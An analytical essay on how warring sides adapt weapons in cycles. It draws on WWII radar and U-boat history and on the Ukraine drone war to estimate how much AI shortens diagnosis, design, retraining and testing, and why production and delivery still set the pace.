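In the Second World War one side did pull away, but until 1943 the advantage in the Atlantic changed hands much as it has in Ukraine. German submarines, known as U-boats, were trying to sink merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them. From mid-1941 British codebreakers regularly read the U-boats' Enigma-encrypted radio messages, and the Admiralty steered convoys around the boats. On 1 February 1942 Germany gave its Atlantic U-boats an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, and for more than ten months the Allies could not read their messages. In June 1942 British aircraft began using radar and a powerful searchlight to find surfaced U-boats at night. By August Germany was fitting its boats with Metox, a receiver that warned crews of approaching radar.

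In March 1943 submarines sank 108 merchant ships. Over the same weeks the Allies introduced several changes. Their aircraft began to carry radar with a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, which Metox could not detect. Long-range Liberator bombers started to cover the middle of the ocean, which few aircraft had been able to reach, and small aircraft carriers joined the convoys. The Allies sank 41 U-boats in May, and on 24 May Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the rest from the main North Atlantic convoy routes. In June submarines sank only 20 merchant ships worldwide.

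| Year | Merchant ships sunk by submarines | U-boats lost | Ships sunk per U-boat lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 432 | 35 | 12 |
| 1942 | 1,160 | About 87 | 13 |
| 1943 | 463 | About 240 | 2 |
| 1944 | 132 | About 245 | 0.5 |

The ship totals come from the official British history of the naval war. They cover every ocean and include ships that Italian and Japanese submarines sank, so the ratios are approximate, but the fall from 13 to 0.5 is too large for that to explain.

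The time that new devices went unanswered also changed. Germany had needed about two months to field a warning receiver against the first night-time radar attacks. Against the 10-centimetre radar it needed more than six months, and the new receiver worked poorly at first. When U-boats returned in September 1943 with a torpedo that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers, Allied escorts were within weeks towing noisemakers to draw it away. The U-boats never seriously threatened the convoys again. Germany's most promising answer was the Type XXI, a submarine that could travel fast under water for long distances. The first left on combat patrol on 30 April 1945, about a week before Germany surrendered.

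Allied resources alone would probably have defeated the German plan to sink ships faster than the Allies could build them. Allied shipyards launched roughly 7 million tons of merchant shipping in 1942 and 14 million in 1943. In 1942, the worst year for losses, the Allies lost 7.8 million tons to all causes. They could have lost the same amount in 1943 and still ended the year with a larger merchant fleet, though thousands more sailors would have died and much more cargo would have been lost.

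New equipment and better tactics probably explain most of the sudden rise in U-boat losses. Shipbuilding doesn't explain it, because the rise took only about two months and a few dozen Liberators were enough to close the gap in air cover. But the new equipment also depended on resources. In 1940 British physicists built the device that made 10-centimetre radar practical, and American factories then helped to produce it in quantity. The Allies had the resources to develop radar, carriers, codebreaking machines and long-range aircraft at the same time, while Germany had to choose between such projects.

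In 1943, the side that adapted faster also had far more shipyards, factories and scientists. Ukraine is trying to adapt faster than an enemy with a larger army and economy, and it relies on other countries for much of its money. The Atlantic campaign is good evidence that a lead can become permanent when the faster side also has more resources, but it is little help in judging whether a poorer side can gain a permanent lead through speed.

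## Which steps of the cycle does AI shorten, and what still sets the pace?

A side with fewer factories and scientists than its enemy can't repeat what the Allies did in 1943, but AI might let it get more from its engineers. How much this helps depends on how much of the adaptation cycle is work that software can do. AI already sorts the combat video that engineers use to train drones to recognise targets. It does much less to refit a production line, carry equipment to the front or teach soldiers to use it.

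### Better weapons and faster redesign

Much of the AI in this war improves a weapon without speeding up its next redesign. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law supplies AI guidance modules at $300 per drone. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a 2025 finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, though the strikes are still imprecise. An army that buys such modules has better drones, but its engineers still need as long as before to answer a new jammer.

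The same goes for AI that speeds up decisions. An official cited by Steckler said image recognition had raised the number of targets American staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. Ukraine uses software from the American company Palantir for a similar purpose. Ukrainian commanders had sometimes waited hours or days for information because dozens of systems could not share data quickly, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). These tools speed up something like Boyd's loop, but a missile that has stopped hitting its targets still needs a redesign.

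Putting AI in a weapon can also make the weapon faster to redesign. If a drone finds its targets with a recognition model, engineers can change what it recognises by retraining the model, without touching the airframe. This turns some hardware problems into software problems, which usually take less time to solve. Ukraine wants computer vision and AI on every drone at the front, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. If it succeeds, many more of the future changes to its drones could be software updates.

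### Finding out what failed

Ukraine's main store of evidence about what works is Delta, a battle-management system that puts drone video, satellite images, sensor readings and soldiers' reports on one digital map. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) describes how a unit uploads a strike video to Delta and specialists at Brave1 check the hit. The unit then earns points to spend on new equipment in an online marketplace. Manufacturers can follow their products' performance almost in real time and change their designs accordingly.

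Ukraine recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, or roughly 8,300 a day. If each video took two minutes to check, checking October's hits would take more than 50 people working full time, not counting videos of flights that hit nothing.

An AI system called Avengers helps monitor drone video. It processes more than 100,000 streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*, from 2025, reported half as many streams but covered only fixed-wing drones.

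Avengers detects targets rather than faults, so its help with diagnosis is indirect. Software that labels what each video contains makes the archive easier to search. An engineer who wants all the videos of night attacks on moving trucks should be able to find them in minutes instead of watching footage for days.

The archive lacks some of the evidence most needed for diagnosis. Units earn points for verified hits, so they have less reason to upload failed flights, and manufacturers probably see more successes than failures. Video also reveals little about jamming. When the link fails, the pilot's screen looks much the same whichever frequency the enemy has blocked, so someone still has to record the signal or examine the wreckage. Ukraine does collect large amounts of data from acoustic sensors and electronic warfare systems. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies,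 said in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) that Ukraine's information on electronic warfare was far more up to date than anyone in the West realised.

Russia was behind in this step in early 2026. Analysts told Euromaidan Press that Russia had no equivalent of Delta and only a patchwork of smaller systems, mostly for senior commanders. It had also relied on Western servers, so it lacked the storage to keep footage from every drone.

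AI cannot find the cause of a failure that nobody recorded, and money alone does not ensure that a military records and organizes its data. The manager of a US Army AI project said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy official said the fleet captured only a tiny fraction of the data its warships produced. Steckler cites both remarks as evidence that the US military can't yet use its own data well.

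### Designing parts and writing code

Researchers at Chongqing University in China have published a system called ChatBearing that uses AI to design rolling bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn with little friction. It combines language models with engineering calculators and a database of thousands of bearings. Given the requirements, it calculates the loads, selects a bearing and predicts how long it will last. The researchers tried it on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines, and on drivetrains for electric vehicles. The work used to take several hours and now takes under three minutes, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI is massively increasing China’s new weapon development speed*.

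That title is much broader than the result, which concerns one standard component. If the old method took four hours, a three-minute method is 80 times faster but saves only half a working day. For a gearbox with ten different bearings, it would save about one working week. Engineers would still have to build the gearbox and run it under load before anyone fitted it to a helicopter.

Security also limits where such tools can be used. China's military design networks aren't connected to the public internet, so most current language models can't run on them. Observatorio Global UDLAP reports that China would first have to build a separate, classified AI infrastructure, and that many experiments therefore remain in non-sensitive research.

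AI should save more time in writing software. Civilian programmers already leave much of their coding to AI models, and radio firmware and drone steering programs are also code. A computer can also check some code within minutes, for example by running new firmware on a radio set up on a workbench. Ukraine has plenty of this software work. Steckler reports that its drones include handmade, 3D-printed and mass-produced models, and that adapting rapidly changing AI software to all of them takes hours of engineering.

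The gain is limited by how much of the work is coding. Russian developers need a week to change a ground robot's frequency, and that includes diagnosis as well as coding. If writing the code takes two of the seven days, doing it ten times faster shortens the job to a little over five days.

### Retraining a model on new combat video

AI's most direct role in the cycle is in retraining, which can use new combat data to change a weapon's behaviour without a new design. Engineers collect video of the new target and label it, usually by marking and naming each object in a frame. They then train the model, check it on video that wasn't used in training, and fit it onto the drone's small computer.

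Labelling takes a lot of human work. Ukraine's training platform, Avengers Labs, holds five million labelled frames, most of them from Delta. At 30 seconds a frame, one person working full-time would need more than 20 years to label them. A Ukrainian developer known as Walrus told Euromaidan Press that labelling data, cleaning it and training the model were always the slowest and most expensive part of building a good one. An older model can generate labels for people to correct, but it will probably make most of its mistakes on the unfamiliar vehicle or drone that made retraining necessary.

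One change by the enemy may also require several new models. Spotting a Shahed at long range differs from tracking a quadcopter 200 metres away, and thermal video at night differs from ordinary video by day. Another developer told Euromaidan Press that each of these tasks needs its own training and evaluation.

The model then has to run on a computer small enough for a cheap drone to carry. Steckler finds that the best object-detection models that fit on such devices perform roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions. A firm that has trained a good model may therefore still have more work to do before the drone can use it.

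Getting access to the data also causes delays. Firms submit their code to a secure platform, where the training takes place, as a defence official explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. They never receive the Ukrainian footage itself. The ministry first checks that a company has no ties to Russia and is not under sanctions. By June 2026, more than 100 Ukrainian companies were training models on another state platform, the Brave1 Dataroom. By contrast, Averre reports that 92 British companies applied to use Avengers Labs and 12 were accepted.

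Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). If the delay were four weeks, a foreign company relying on this data would need more than four weeks to respond to a change at the front, however fast its computers were.

The enemy also adapts to the models. Both armies use inflatable and plywood decoys, fake bunkers, smoke, and cloaks that hide body heat. A model trained to detect tanks may mistake plywood tanks for real ones. Engineers then need video of both to retrain it to tell them apart, and they can collect that video only after the decoys have begun to work.

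### Testing with recordings and real flights

Recorded combat video makes some tests much faster. The Brave1 Dataroom lets firms train and test models, starting with those that detect and intercept enemy drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The Dataroom holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shaheds. A firm with enough computing power could run a new model on thousands of recorded approaches in an afternoon and count how many drones it misses.

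Developers can use recorded flight video to test whether the model detects the target, but the video is a poor test of steering. If the new software would have turned left where the original pilot turned right, the video doesn't show what the camera would have captured. A simulator can calculate that view if its builders know how the interceptor, the target and the weather behave.

Simulator builders often do not know how the enemy will behave. Russia's Geran-3, for example, turned out to cruise well below its expected top speed. A simulator that assumed the top speed would have made Ukraine's interceptors look almost useless against it. Builders can correct such an error only after they have tracked the real drone, so even very fast computing cannot remove the wait for the enemy to fly it.

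Physical trials remain necessary for the same reason. Ukraine runs a test site called the Iron Range, where manufacturers try new equipment alongside military experts. In its first year, it received nearly 750 applications and carried out more than 550 tests, or about 11 a week, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. Adding ranges and staff would let a site like this run more tests at once, but it wouldn't shorten a two-hour endurance test.

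The largest reduction in testing time so far came from changing the rules. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. Steckler reports that it now takes as little as two weeks. The weapons were cheap enough to abandon if they failed. As one soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Ukraine also could not wait for lengthy testing.

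### Getting updates and equipment to the troops

Sending a software update takes little time, so AI can save little there. The delays come before and after sending it. Clark and colleagues propose that the United States build secure channels that could deliver tested updates to front-line units within hours.

The people who receive an update also have to accept it. During the fighting between the US Navy and the Houthis in Yemen in 2024, a warship captain postponed an AI-based software update because of doubts about using the system in combat. Steckler attributes this to a lack of doctrine and training. The captain's caution was understandable, since unexpected changes in how familiar equipment behaves could be dangerous during a missile attack.

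New software also has to work with the systems already in use. NATO Allied Command Transformation has developed an AI model for Ukraine, but says it is still being integrated into Delta, which more than 200,000 members of Ukraine's forces use. The model could spread to those users quickly once integration is finished, but it can't help soldiers at the front until then.

Equipment that demands new skills takes longer. Ukrainian soldiers say an FPV pilot needs about three months of training to be even minimally effective, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Complicated weapons take longer still. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine could have F-16 fighters, and Ukraine's top pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently.

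AI could shorten some of this training by taking over the hardest part of the flight. A pilot who only marks a target needs less practice than one who steers into it by hand. But one analyst cited by Steckler estimates that at least 80% of a drone mission's success still depends on the pilot's skill, and Ukraine is still recruiting pilots even though it has more autonomous technology than before.

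### How much faster the whole cycle becomes

Suppose a cycle takes eight weeks. Diagnosis takes one week, design and coding two, testing two, changes to production two, and delivery and training one. These numbers are invented. The table shows how the total changes when AI speeds up some of the steps.

| Step | Weeks without AI | Design ten times faster | Diagnosis and testing ten times faster too | All three steps take no time |
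|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Design and code | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Production changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Delivery and training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **6.2** | **3.5** | **3** |

Making design ten times faster shortens the cycle by less than a quarter, and making it a thousand times faster would save only about another day and a half. If diagnosis and testing also become ten times faster, the cycle falls to 3.5 weeks, but it can't fall below three weeks unless production, delivery or training speeds up. This is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up part of a job is limited by the time the rest of it takes.

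The 3.5-week figure is optimistic because it assumes AI speeds up all the testing. If one of the two testing weeks is spent on physical trials that can't go faster, the cycle takes 4.4 weeks.

AI shortens the cycle more when a change needs only software. Without the two weeks for production, the original cycle takes six weeks, and speeding up the same three steps tenfold reduces it to 1.5 weeks. That is four times as fast, compared with 2.3 times for a hardware change. If delivery and training also took one day instead of a week, a software change would take four or five days. AI could therefore speed up changes to radios and recognition models much more than changes to airframes and engines.

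Even the slower hardware cycle would help. If the enemy introduces a new weapon every 12 weeks and the countermeasure takes eight weeks, the enemy has an unanswered advantage 67% of the time. Cutting the response to 3.5 weeks reduces that to 29%. An enemy that uses AI to introduce new weapons more often would reduce this gain.

A shorter cycle does not always mean more cycles a year. Engineers can start on the next problem while the factory is still preparing for the last change, so several cycles may overlap. But if a factory needs two weeks for each change and handles one at a time, it can make at most 26 changes a year. AI would get each change to the troops four and a half weeks sooner, but that limit would not rise unless the factory could switch faster.

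Factories are slow to switch to a new design because workers have to adjust machines, check the first units and use up or discard old parts. A 3D printer or a computer-controlled cutting machine can start on a new shape as soon as it has the file, which helps with frames and casings but not with a missing radio chip. Steckler describes an American maker of unmanned ships that has to wait for electronic parts with only two or three suppliers in the world. The company also has to compete with data-centre builders for engines from the same production lines, so in this case the AI boom is delaying a weapon.

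### Reviews, budgets and habits

In the eight-week example, each step starts as soon as the last one ends. In a large peacetime military, people often have to wait for permission or money. Clark and colleagues identify three barriers in the United States. The people who fight are separate from those who buy equipment, so news of a failure may be slow to reach anyone who can pay for a solution. Military operations and intelligence fall under different legal authorities, which makes it harder to tell engineers what a unit has learned about the enemy. The budget pays for needs that officials predicted, so money for an unexpected problem has to come from somewhere else.

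These barriers add weeks for classification reviews, months for moving money and years for formal approvals. Suppose an eight-week cycle also has to wait three weeks for a classification review and 12 for funding, for a total of 23 weeks. AI that makes diagnosis, design and testing ten times faster would cut the total only to 18.5 weeks, while removing the two waits without AI would cut it to eight. Doing both would cut it to 3.5. Clark and colleagues similarly write that AI without better infrastructure only thinks faster "inside the same bottlenecks".

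Steckler's Carnegie study, which draws on service as a US Army aviation officer, lists more barriers: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, the integration of new systems into units, and human oversight. Oversight differs from the others because a rule that a commander must approve each strike slows the use of a drone but does little to delay the next version.

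The study's best example of a cultural barrier concerns diagnosis. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The Shadows were slow to launch and could not fly in some of the wind and rain that the Apaches could handle, and some units left them behind when they deployed for combat. Junior leaders had few ways to report the problem, and the Army tended to promote people who reported success. The programme lasted until 2025, and Steckler says the Army was still publishing papers praising it in 2024, months after announcing its end. Better software would have made little difference, because the pilots already knew what was wrong.

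The Pentagon's Replicator programme shows how budgets and contracts can delay new weapons. It began in 2023 and promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. It had no budget line of its own, so it used money from the Army, Navy and Air Force, and therefore had to use their existing contracts. Most of the systems it delivered were Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each. Many Ukrainian attack drones cost less than $1,000.

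Ukraine removed several of these barriers with two-week approvals and an online marketplace, which had delivered more than 774,000 pieces of equipment by November 2026, according to Averre. The United States has also moved faster. SpektreWorks, with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for an attack drone copied from the Shahed, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. That is still much slower than changing an existing Ukrainian drone, but it involved a complete aircraft.

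China may be loosening its purchasing rules too. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that most of the Chinese military's published requests for AI systems have small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. CSET interprets this as a sign of experiments and rapid prototyping. A prototype delivered in six months may take much longer to reach soldiers, so these timelines cover only part of the cycle.

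AI could help with the paperwork. Steckler thinks it could speed up any of the approvals and preparations that precede an American drone mission. Classification reviews mostly involve reading documents, so a language model could probably do much of the first reading if the military allowed it to run on classified networks. An official would still have to decide what to release, and a cautious official might take as long as before.

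New rules can also fail to speed up weapons development. The Pentagon has abolished its slow formal process for setting weapons requirements and put whole groups of weapons under single offices. Steckler warns that manufacturers may now be less certain what to build. The F-35 fighter programme has had a single office with authority across three services since 2001, but it still ran more than a decade late.

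A major war would probably remove much of the bureaucracy and political resistance, as it did in Ukraine. But Steckler expects the shortages of factories and parts to last longest, because a government can't order companies to produce components they don't yet know how to make. In the table, those shortages affect the two weeks of production, which AI did not shorten.

### When a fast update fails

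Some delays exist because earlier weapons failed without them. The US military rushed the M-16 rifle to marines in Vietnam, and it often jammed. In the Second World War the B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and the Americans lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire. Steckler gives the Switchblade drone as a more recent example. Limited early testing left it unprepared for the electronic warfare in Ukraine, where it performed poorly.

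Software can fail in less obvious ways, such as when fixing one problem creates another. Developers of self-driving cars call this a seesaw effect. In one case, engineers trained cars on crash data to teach them to avoid crashes, but the cars began to swerve so violently that they crashed more often. Similarly, a drone model retrained in a hurry to ignore plywood tanks might start to ignore real ones. To catch this, engineers have to test each update on the old targets as well as the new ones, so the number of tests needed grows with every change.

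Whether skipping tests saves time depends on how often untested changes fail. Suppose testing takes two weeks of the eight-week cycle and 90% of tested changes work. If each failure means repeating the full cycle, a working change takes 8.9 weeks on average. Without testing, the cycle takes six weeks, but working changes arrive sooner on average only if more than about two thirds of untested changes work. If half of them work, the average rises to 12 weeks.

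Faster testing gives engineers less reason to skip it. In the 3.5-week cycle, tests take only 0.2 weeks, so skipping them saves time only if at least 85% of untested changes work. These figures count only the engineers' time. They leave out the risk to soldiers, who may be killed before they can report that an update has stopped their jammer from working.

Ukraine's habit of abandoning whatever fails is reasonable for a cheap drone with a pilot, because one bad drone usually ruins only one mission. A bad update can affect every drone that receives it, perhaps on the same day. A channel that can reach the whole army within hours is also an attractive target for enemy hackers, who could use it to send their own update. These risks are a good reason to keep some security checks even when they add time.

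An army can limit the damage by sending each update to one brigade first and keeping the old version ready to reinstall. Waiting three days for that brigade's results would make the 3.5-week cycle about 12% longer. The enemy might use those days to figure out what has changed, but most of the army would still have working equipment.

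## How does the slower side catch up?

An army that works out what its enemy has changed can counter the change, copy it, or do both. Ukraine's copy of the fibre-optic drone didn't stop the Russian ones, but it gave Ukrainian crews a drone that Russia couldn't jam either. In the gap equation, copying can stop a faster side's lead from growing, so it matters how and how quickly the slower side learns.

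### Wreckage, parts, video, spies and allies

On 13 July 1944 an inexperienced German night-fighter crew got lost and landed in Suffolk, England. Their aircraft carried a radar called SN-2 and a receiver that homed in on the tail-warning radar of British bombers. According to the RAF officer Rob O'Dell in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute…*, British intelligence had known about neither. Within days British bombers were confusing SN-2, and they soon stopped carrying the tail-warning radar. The British could respond so quickly because they already had a type of foil strip that worked against SN-2, which they had used to deceive German coastal radar on D-Day.

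Germany needed much longer to exploit a British radar called H2S, which showed bomber crews the ground below them. The Germans recovered a set from a bomber that crashed near Rotterdam in early February 1943, days after the RAF first used the radar. They had barely begun their own research on such radars, and did not start fitting night fighters with a receiver that could detect H2S until November.

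Captured drones reveal more about hardware than about software. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) reports that engineers can replicate a hardware design in weeks, but that both sides encrypt their software. It also says that Russia is three to six months behind Ukrainian innovations, but that it can counter one in two or three days. Both figures could be right if the shorter one refers to jamming and the longer one to building an equivalent weapon, but the article does not explain what either figure measures.

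A follower can buy parts instead of copying them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) examined 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems and found that more than half came from companies based in the United States, despite sanctions. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* attributes 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory to American firms. Most of the components were ordinary commercial electronics. Buying from abroad saves years of development, but the supplier can sometimes cut off the buyer, as happened when Russia lost access to Starlink.

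Drone units reveal their tactics in the videos they post online. According to Defense.info, Russian forces monitor social media and study combat footage systematically. Tactics are hard to trace to a particular video, so the best-dated case involves how units are organised. Ukraine expanded its Drone Line, a programme of elite drone regiments and brigades, around the beginning of 2025. A Russian army began an experiment with the same name that summer.

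Spies can obtain a design that the enemy has never used. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test. Soviet engineers had to build reactors and produce plutonium before they could test a close copy in August 1949. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that the physics of nuclear fission has been known for nearly a century and only nine countries have built a bomb.

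Allies can supply both the design and the first batch of weapons. Russia began using Iranian Shahed drones in August 2022, and by 2023 it had set up its own factories, with a target of 6,000 a year.

| What the follower learned about | How | What it achieved | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| German SN-2 radar | Aircraft landed by mistake, July 1944 | Countermeasure | Days |
| British H2S radar | Crashed bomber, February 1943 | Receiver that could detect it | Nine months |
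| Russian fibre-optic drone | Captured drone, March 2024 | Working copy | One week |
| Russian fibre-optic drone | Captured drone, March 2024 | Adequate supply | Well over a year |
| Ukraine's Drone Line | Not known | Russian experiment | About six months |
| American plutonium bomb | Espionage, June 1945 | Tested copy | Four years |
| Iranian Shahed | Purchase from an ally, 2022 | Production in Russia | About a year |

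The follower caught up quickly when it already had what it needed to use the knowledge, and slowly when it had to build factories or develop a new kind of equipment.

### Sharing lessons among allies

In a paper for SCSP, Mick Ryan argues that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have formed a "learning and adaptation bloc". They have no formal alliance, but separate agreements let them exchange what they learn about modern war. Ryan sums up the danger as "One Learns, All Can Learn". In earlier wars, lessons passed slowly between countries, but now every member of such a group could receive a lesson almost as soon as one of them had analysed it.

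Ryan writes that these countries could share lessons in real time, but gives no dated example of a lesson passing from Russia to China. The paper also recommends more research into how knowledge moves between these countries and how much more effective it makes their armies. Laird (2025), in *The Learning Wars*, says that Russia already shares tactical innovations with China and North Korea in real time. But the passage Laird quotes from an American intelligence assessment states only that the countries share battlefield lessons and work together on technology and on evading sanctions, and doesn't mention how quickly they share those lessons.

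North Korea's case is more concrete because its soldiers have gained experience fighting alongside the Russians. China has sent no comparable force, so its officers have to learn from reports, and Ryan lists several possible obstacles. Corruption and rivalry between the services have slowed earlier Chinese reforms, and political indoctrination may discourage commanders from trying new ideas. An army also has to act on the lessons it receives, as the Russian army's slow start in 2022 showed.

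The bloc's main contribution to drone warfare in Ukraine has probably been the Shahed. Russia learns more about fighting Ukraine at the front every day than the bloc's other members could teach it. Sharing within the bloc could matter more in a later war. Laird reports that Ryan thinks China is unlikely to learn as slowly at the start of a conflict as Russia did.

### Rubicon

For the first two years of the full-scale war, much Russian drone development depended on volunteers and private donors. Some of their projects worked well, but what they learned did not reach the whole army. On 2 August 2024 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, founded the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies to bring research, purchasing, training and combat units into one organisation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) describes the center as partly a reaction to Ukraine's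 drone units and its Drone Line. The drone units are more likely to have been the model, because Ukraine expanded the Drone Line only after Rubicon was founded.

Rubicon adopted several Ukrainian practices. Its detachments go where the fighting matters most, as Ukraine's elite drone units do, and they receive equipment directly from manufacturers and report back to them. The centre has one group that takes apart captured equipment and another that analyses open sources and media. It also trains crews from ordinary units in new tactics.

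Unlike its models, Rubicon is a single ministry organisation with a fairly narrow combat task. Its detachments mostly attack Ukrainian drone crews and supply routes some distance behind the front, so that the infantry at the front run short of food, ammunition and drone support. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2025) says that Rubicon also concentrated on a few drone models. The article credits Rubicon with pioneering the fibre-optic drone, which cannot be right, because Ukrainian soldiers found one five months before Rubicon was set up. Rubicon may well have helped to spread it.

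Russia also adapted Ukraine's idea for its own Drone Line. Ukraine's programme created five regiments and brigades to extend the zone in which drones could hit Russian troops from 10 to 15 km. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026), Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army instead divided its 32 km of front into 18 sectors in two bands. Crews in the nearer band attacked everything up to 5 km beyond the Ukrainian front line, and crews in the second attacked supplies between 5 and 10 km. Rubicon attacked targets beyond 10 km. The whole army group had adopted the system by the end of the summer and had about 1,700 drone crews by the autumn.

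Rubicon's best-documented results come from 2025, when its detachments played a key part in driving Ukrainian troops out of the Kursk region. Several then supported the offensive around Pokrovsk. Ukrainian brigades near Kostiantynivka attributed some Russian advances to Rubicon, because the brigades could no longer supply their positions. But Russia failed to exploit its deep infiltration near Dobropillia in August, and even the densest concentration of drone crews on the front did not produce a breakthrough that autumn.

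Rubicon's own figures are more favorable. It claimed to have hit 5.7 times as many targets in March 2026 as in March 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s Rubicon center claims it ramped up kill rate of Ukrainian forces*. Its staff grew from about 1,450 to about 5,000 over roughly the same period. If the claim is accurate, hits per person rose by about 65%, and most of the increase in total hits came from added staff.

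That growth had drawbacks. Rubicon lowered its entry standards and took drone teams from regular brigades, which probably weakened those brigades. About 600 people left with its first commander for a rival drone brigade, and there have been several attempts to shrink or remove its research centre. A large organisation also presents large targets. In November 2026 Ukraine's General Staff reported a strike on Rubicon in occupied Berdiansk (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says the Russian drone unit that hunts Ukrainian logistics became the target*).

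### One centre or many workshops

Central direction can make up for having fewer ideas by spreading each one more widely. Suppose 20 workshops each produce one useful improvement a month, and each improvement reaches three of an army's 20 brigades. The average brigade gets three improvements a month. If a centre picks only six of the 20 but sends them to every brigade, each brigade gets six. But the centre also discards 14 good ideas, and when it picks a bad one, every brigade gets it.

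This roughly matches the Foreign Policy Research Institute's account that Ukraine usually innovates first and Russia copies the result, often spreading it more effectively. *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization*, a 2026 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, predicts that the Russian advantage will fade. It argues that Moscow can mobilise resources quickly but struggles to keep innovating, and that Ukraine's looser network is harder to disrupt.

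But this contrast is easy to overstate. According to CSIS, civilian engineers and volunteers designed Russia's cheap Molniya drone in garages, and the state paid for mass production only after the drone had worked in combat. Russia therefore has many small developers too, and its ministry buys proven ideas more than it invents new ones. Ukraine, meanwhile, has become more centralised by gathering elite crews into its Unmanned Systems Forces, which, like Russia's Rubicon, took many of the best pilots from ordinary brigades. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, quoted in RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine’s drone warriors* (2025), said that Ukraine needed a clear, centralised plan of its own to counter Rubicon. Each side is copying the other's organisation as well as its weapons, so a lasting lead from organisation alone is less likely.

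### Using an innovation reveals it

An army cannot use a new weapon in combat without showing the enemy what to copy or counter. The best-known case is Window, the British code name for strips of foil that bombers dropped to confuse radar. A strip half as long as a radar's wavelength strongly reflects the radar's signal. Germany's Würzburg radars, which directed guns, searchlights and fighters, had a wavelength of 53.5 cm, so the strips were about 27 cm long. They also worked against the 61 cm radar on German night fighters.

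Britain had a workable method by early 1942, and Germany was testing its own strips, called Düppel, at about the same time. Both held back because they feared the other would copy them, as the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* confirms. Britain used the delay to modify its radars. In Germany, the test results so alarmed Hermann Göring that he banned further experiments in case the secret leaked. The ban included work on countermeasures, so Germany had prepared none even though it knew about the threat.

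On the night of 24–25 July 1943, 746 British bombers dropped 92 million strips on their way to Hamburg, producing radar echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft. German controllers could not direct their fighters, and searchlights swung aimlessly. The RAF returned three more times within ten days, and the raids killed tens of thousands of people.

| Raid or period | Share of bombers lost |
|---|---|
| Hamburg, July 1942, without Window | 7.2% |
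| Hamburg, 24–25 July 1943, first use | 1.5% |
| Next three Hamburg raids | 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1% |
| Peenemünde, 17–18 August 1943 | 7% |
| Raids on Germany, November 1943 | 4.1% |
| Raids on Germany, January 1944 | 6.3% |
| Nuremberg, 30–31 March 1944 | 11.9% |

Germany's first effective response was a change of tactics. The strips hid individual bombers but revealed the route of the whole formation. Controllers broadcast a running commentary on its position, and fighter crews flew into the formation and looked for bombers themselves. They first did this in strength at Peenemünde, 24 days after Window's first use. New equipment took longer, but by early 1944 most night fighters had SN-2, a radar on a frequency the original strips did not affect. It worked until the lost crew landed in Suffolk that July.

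Weather and distance also affected these losses. A thunderstorm brought down some of the bombers on the last Hamburg raid, and bright moonlight helped the fighters at Peenemünde. Even so, Window made British bombers much safer from fighters for only a few weeks, although it went on confusing anti-aircraft guns. Strong winds scattered the strips and the bombers on the night of 24–25 March 1944, however, and O'Dell attributes 50 of the 72 losses to radar-guided guns.

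Britain had feared that Germany would copy its foil, and on 7–8 October 1943, less than 11 weeks after Hamburg, German bombers dropped Düppel over England. It did little harm because Germany had few bombers left to send. If foil saves three bombers in every hundred, a side that sends 700 saves 21, while a side that sends 50 saves one or two. An innovation can therefore be worth using even when the enemy is certain to copy it, if the enemy has less use for it.

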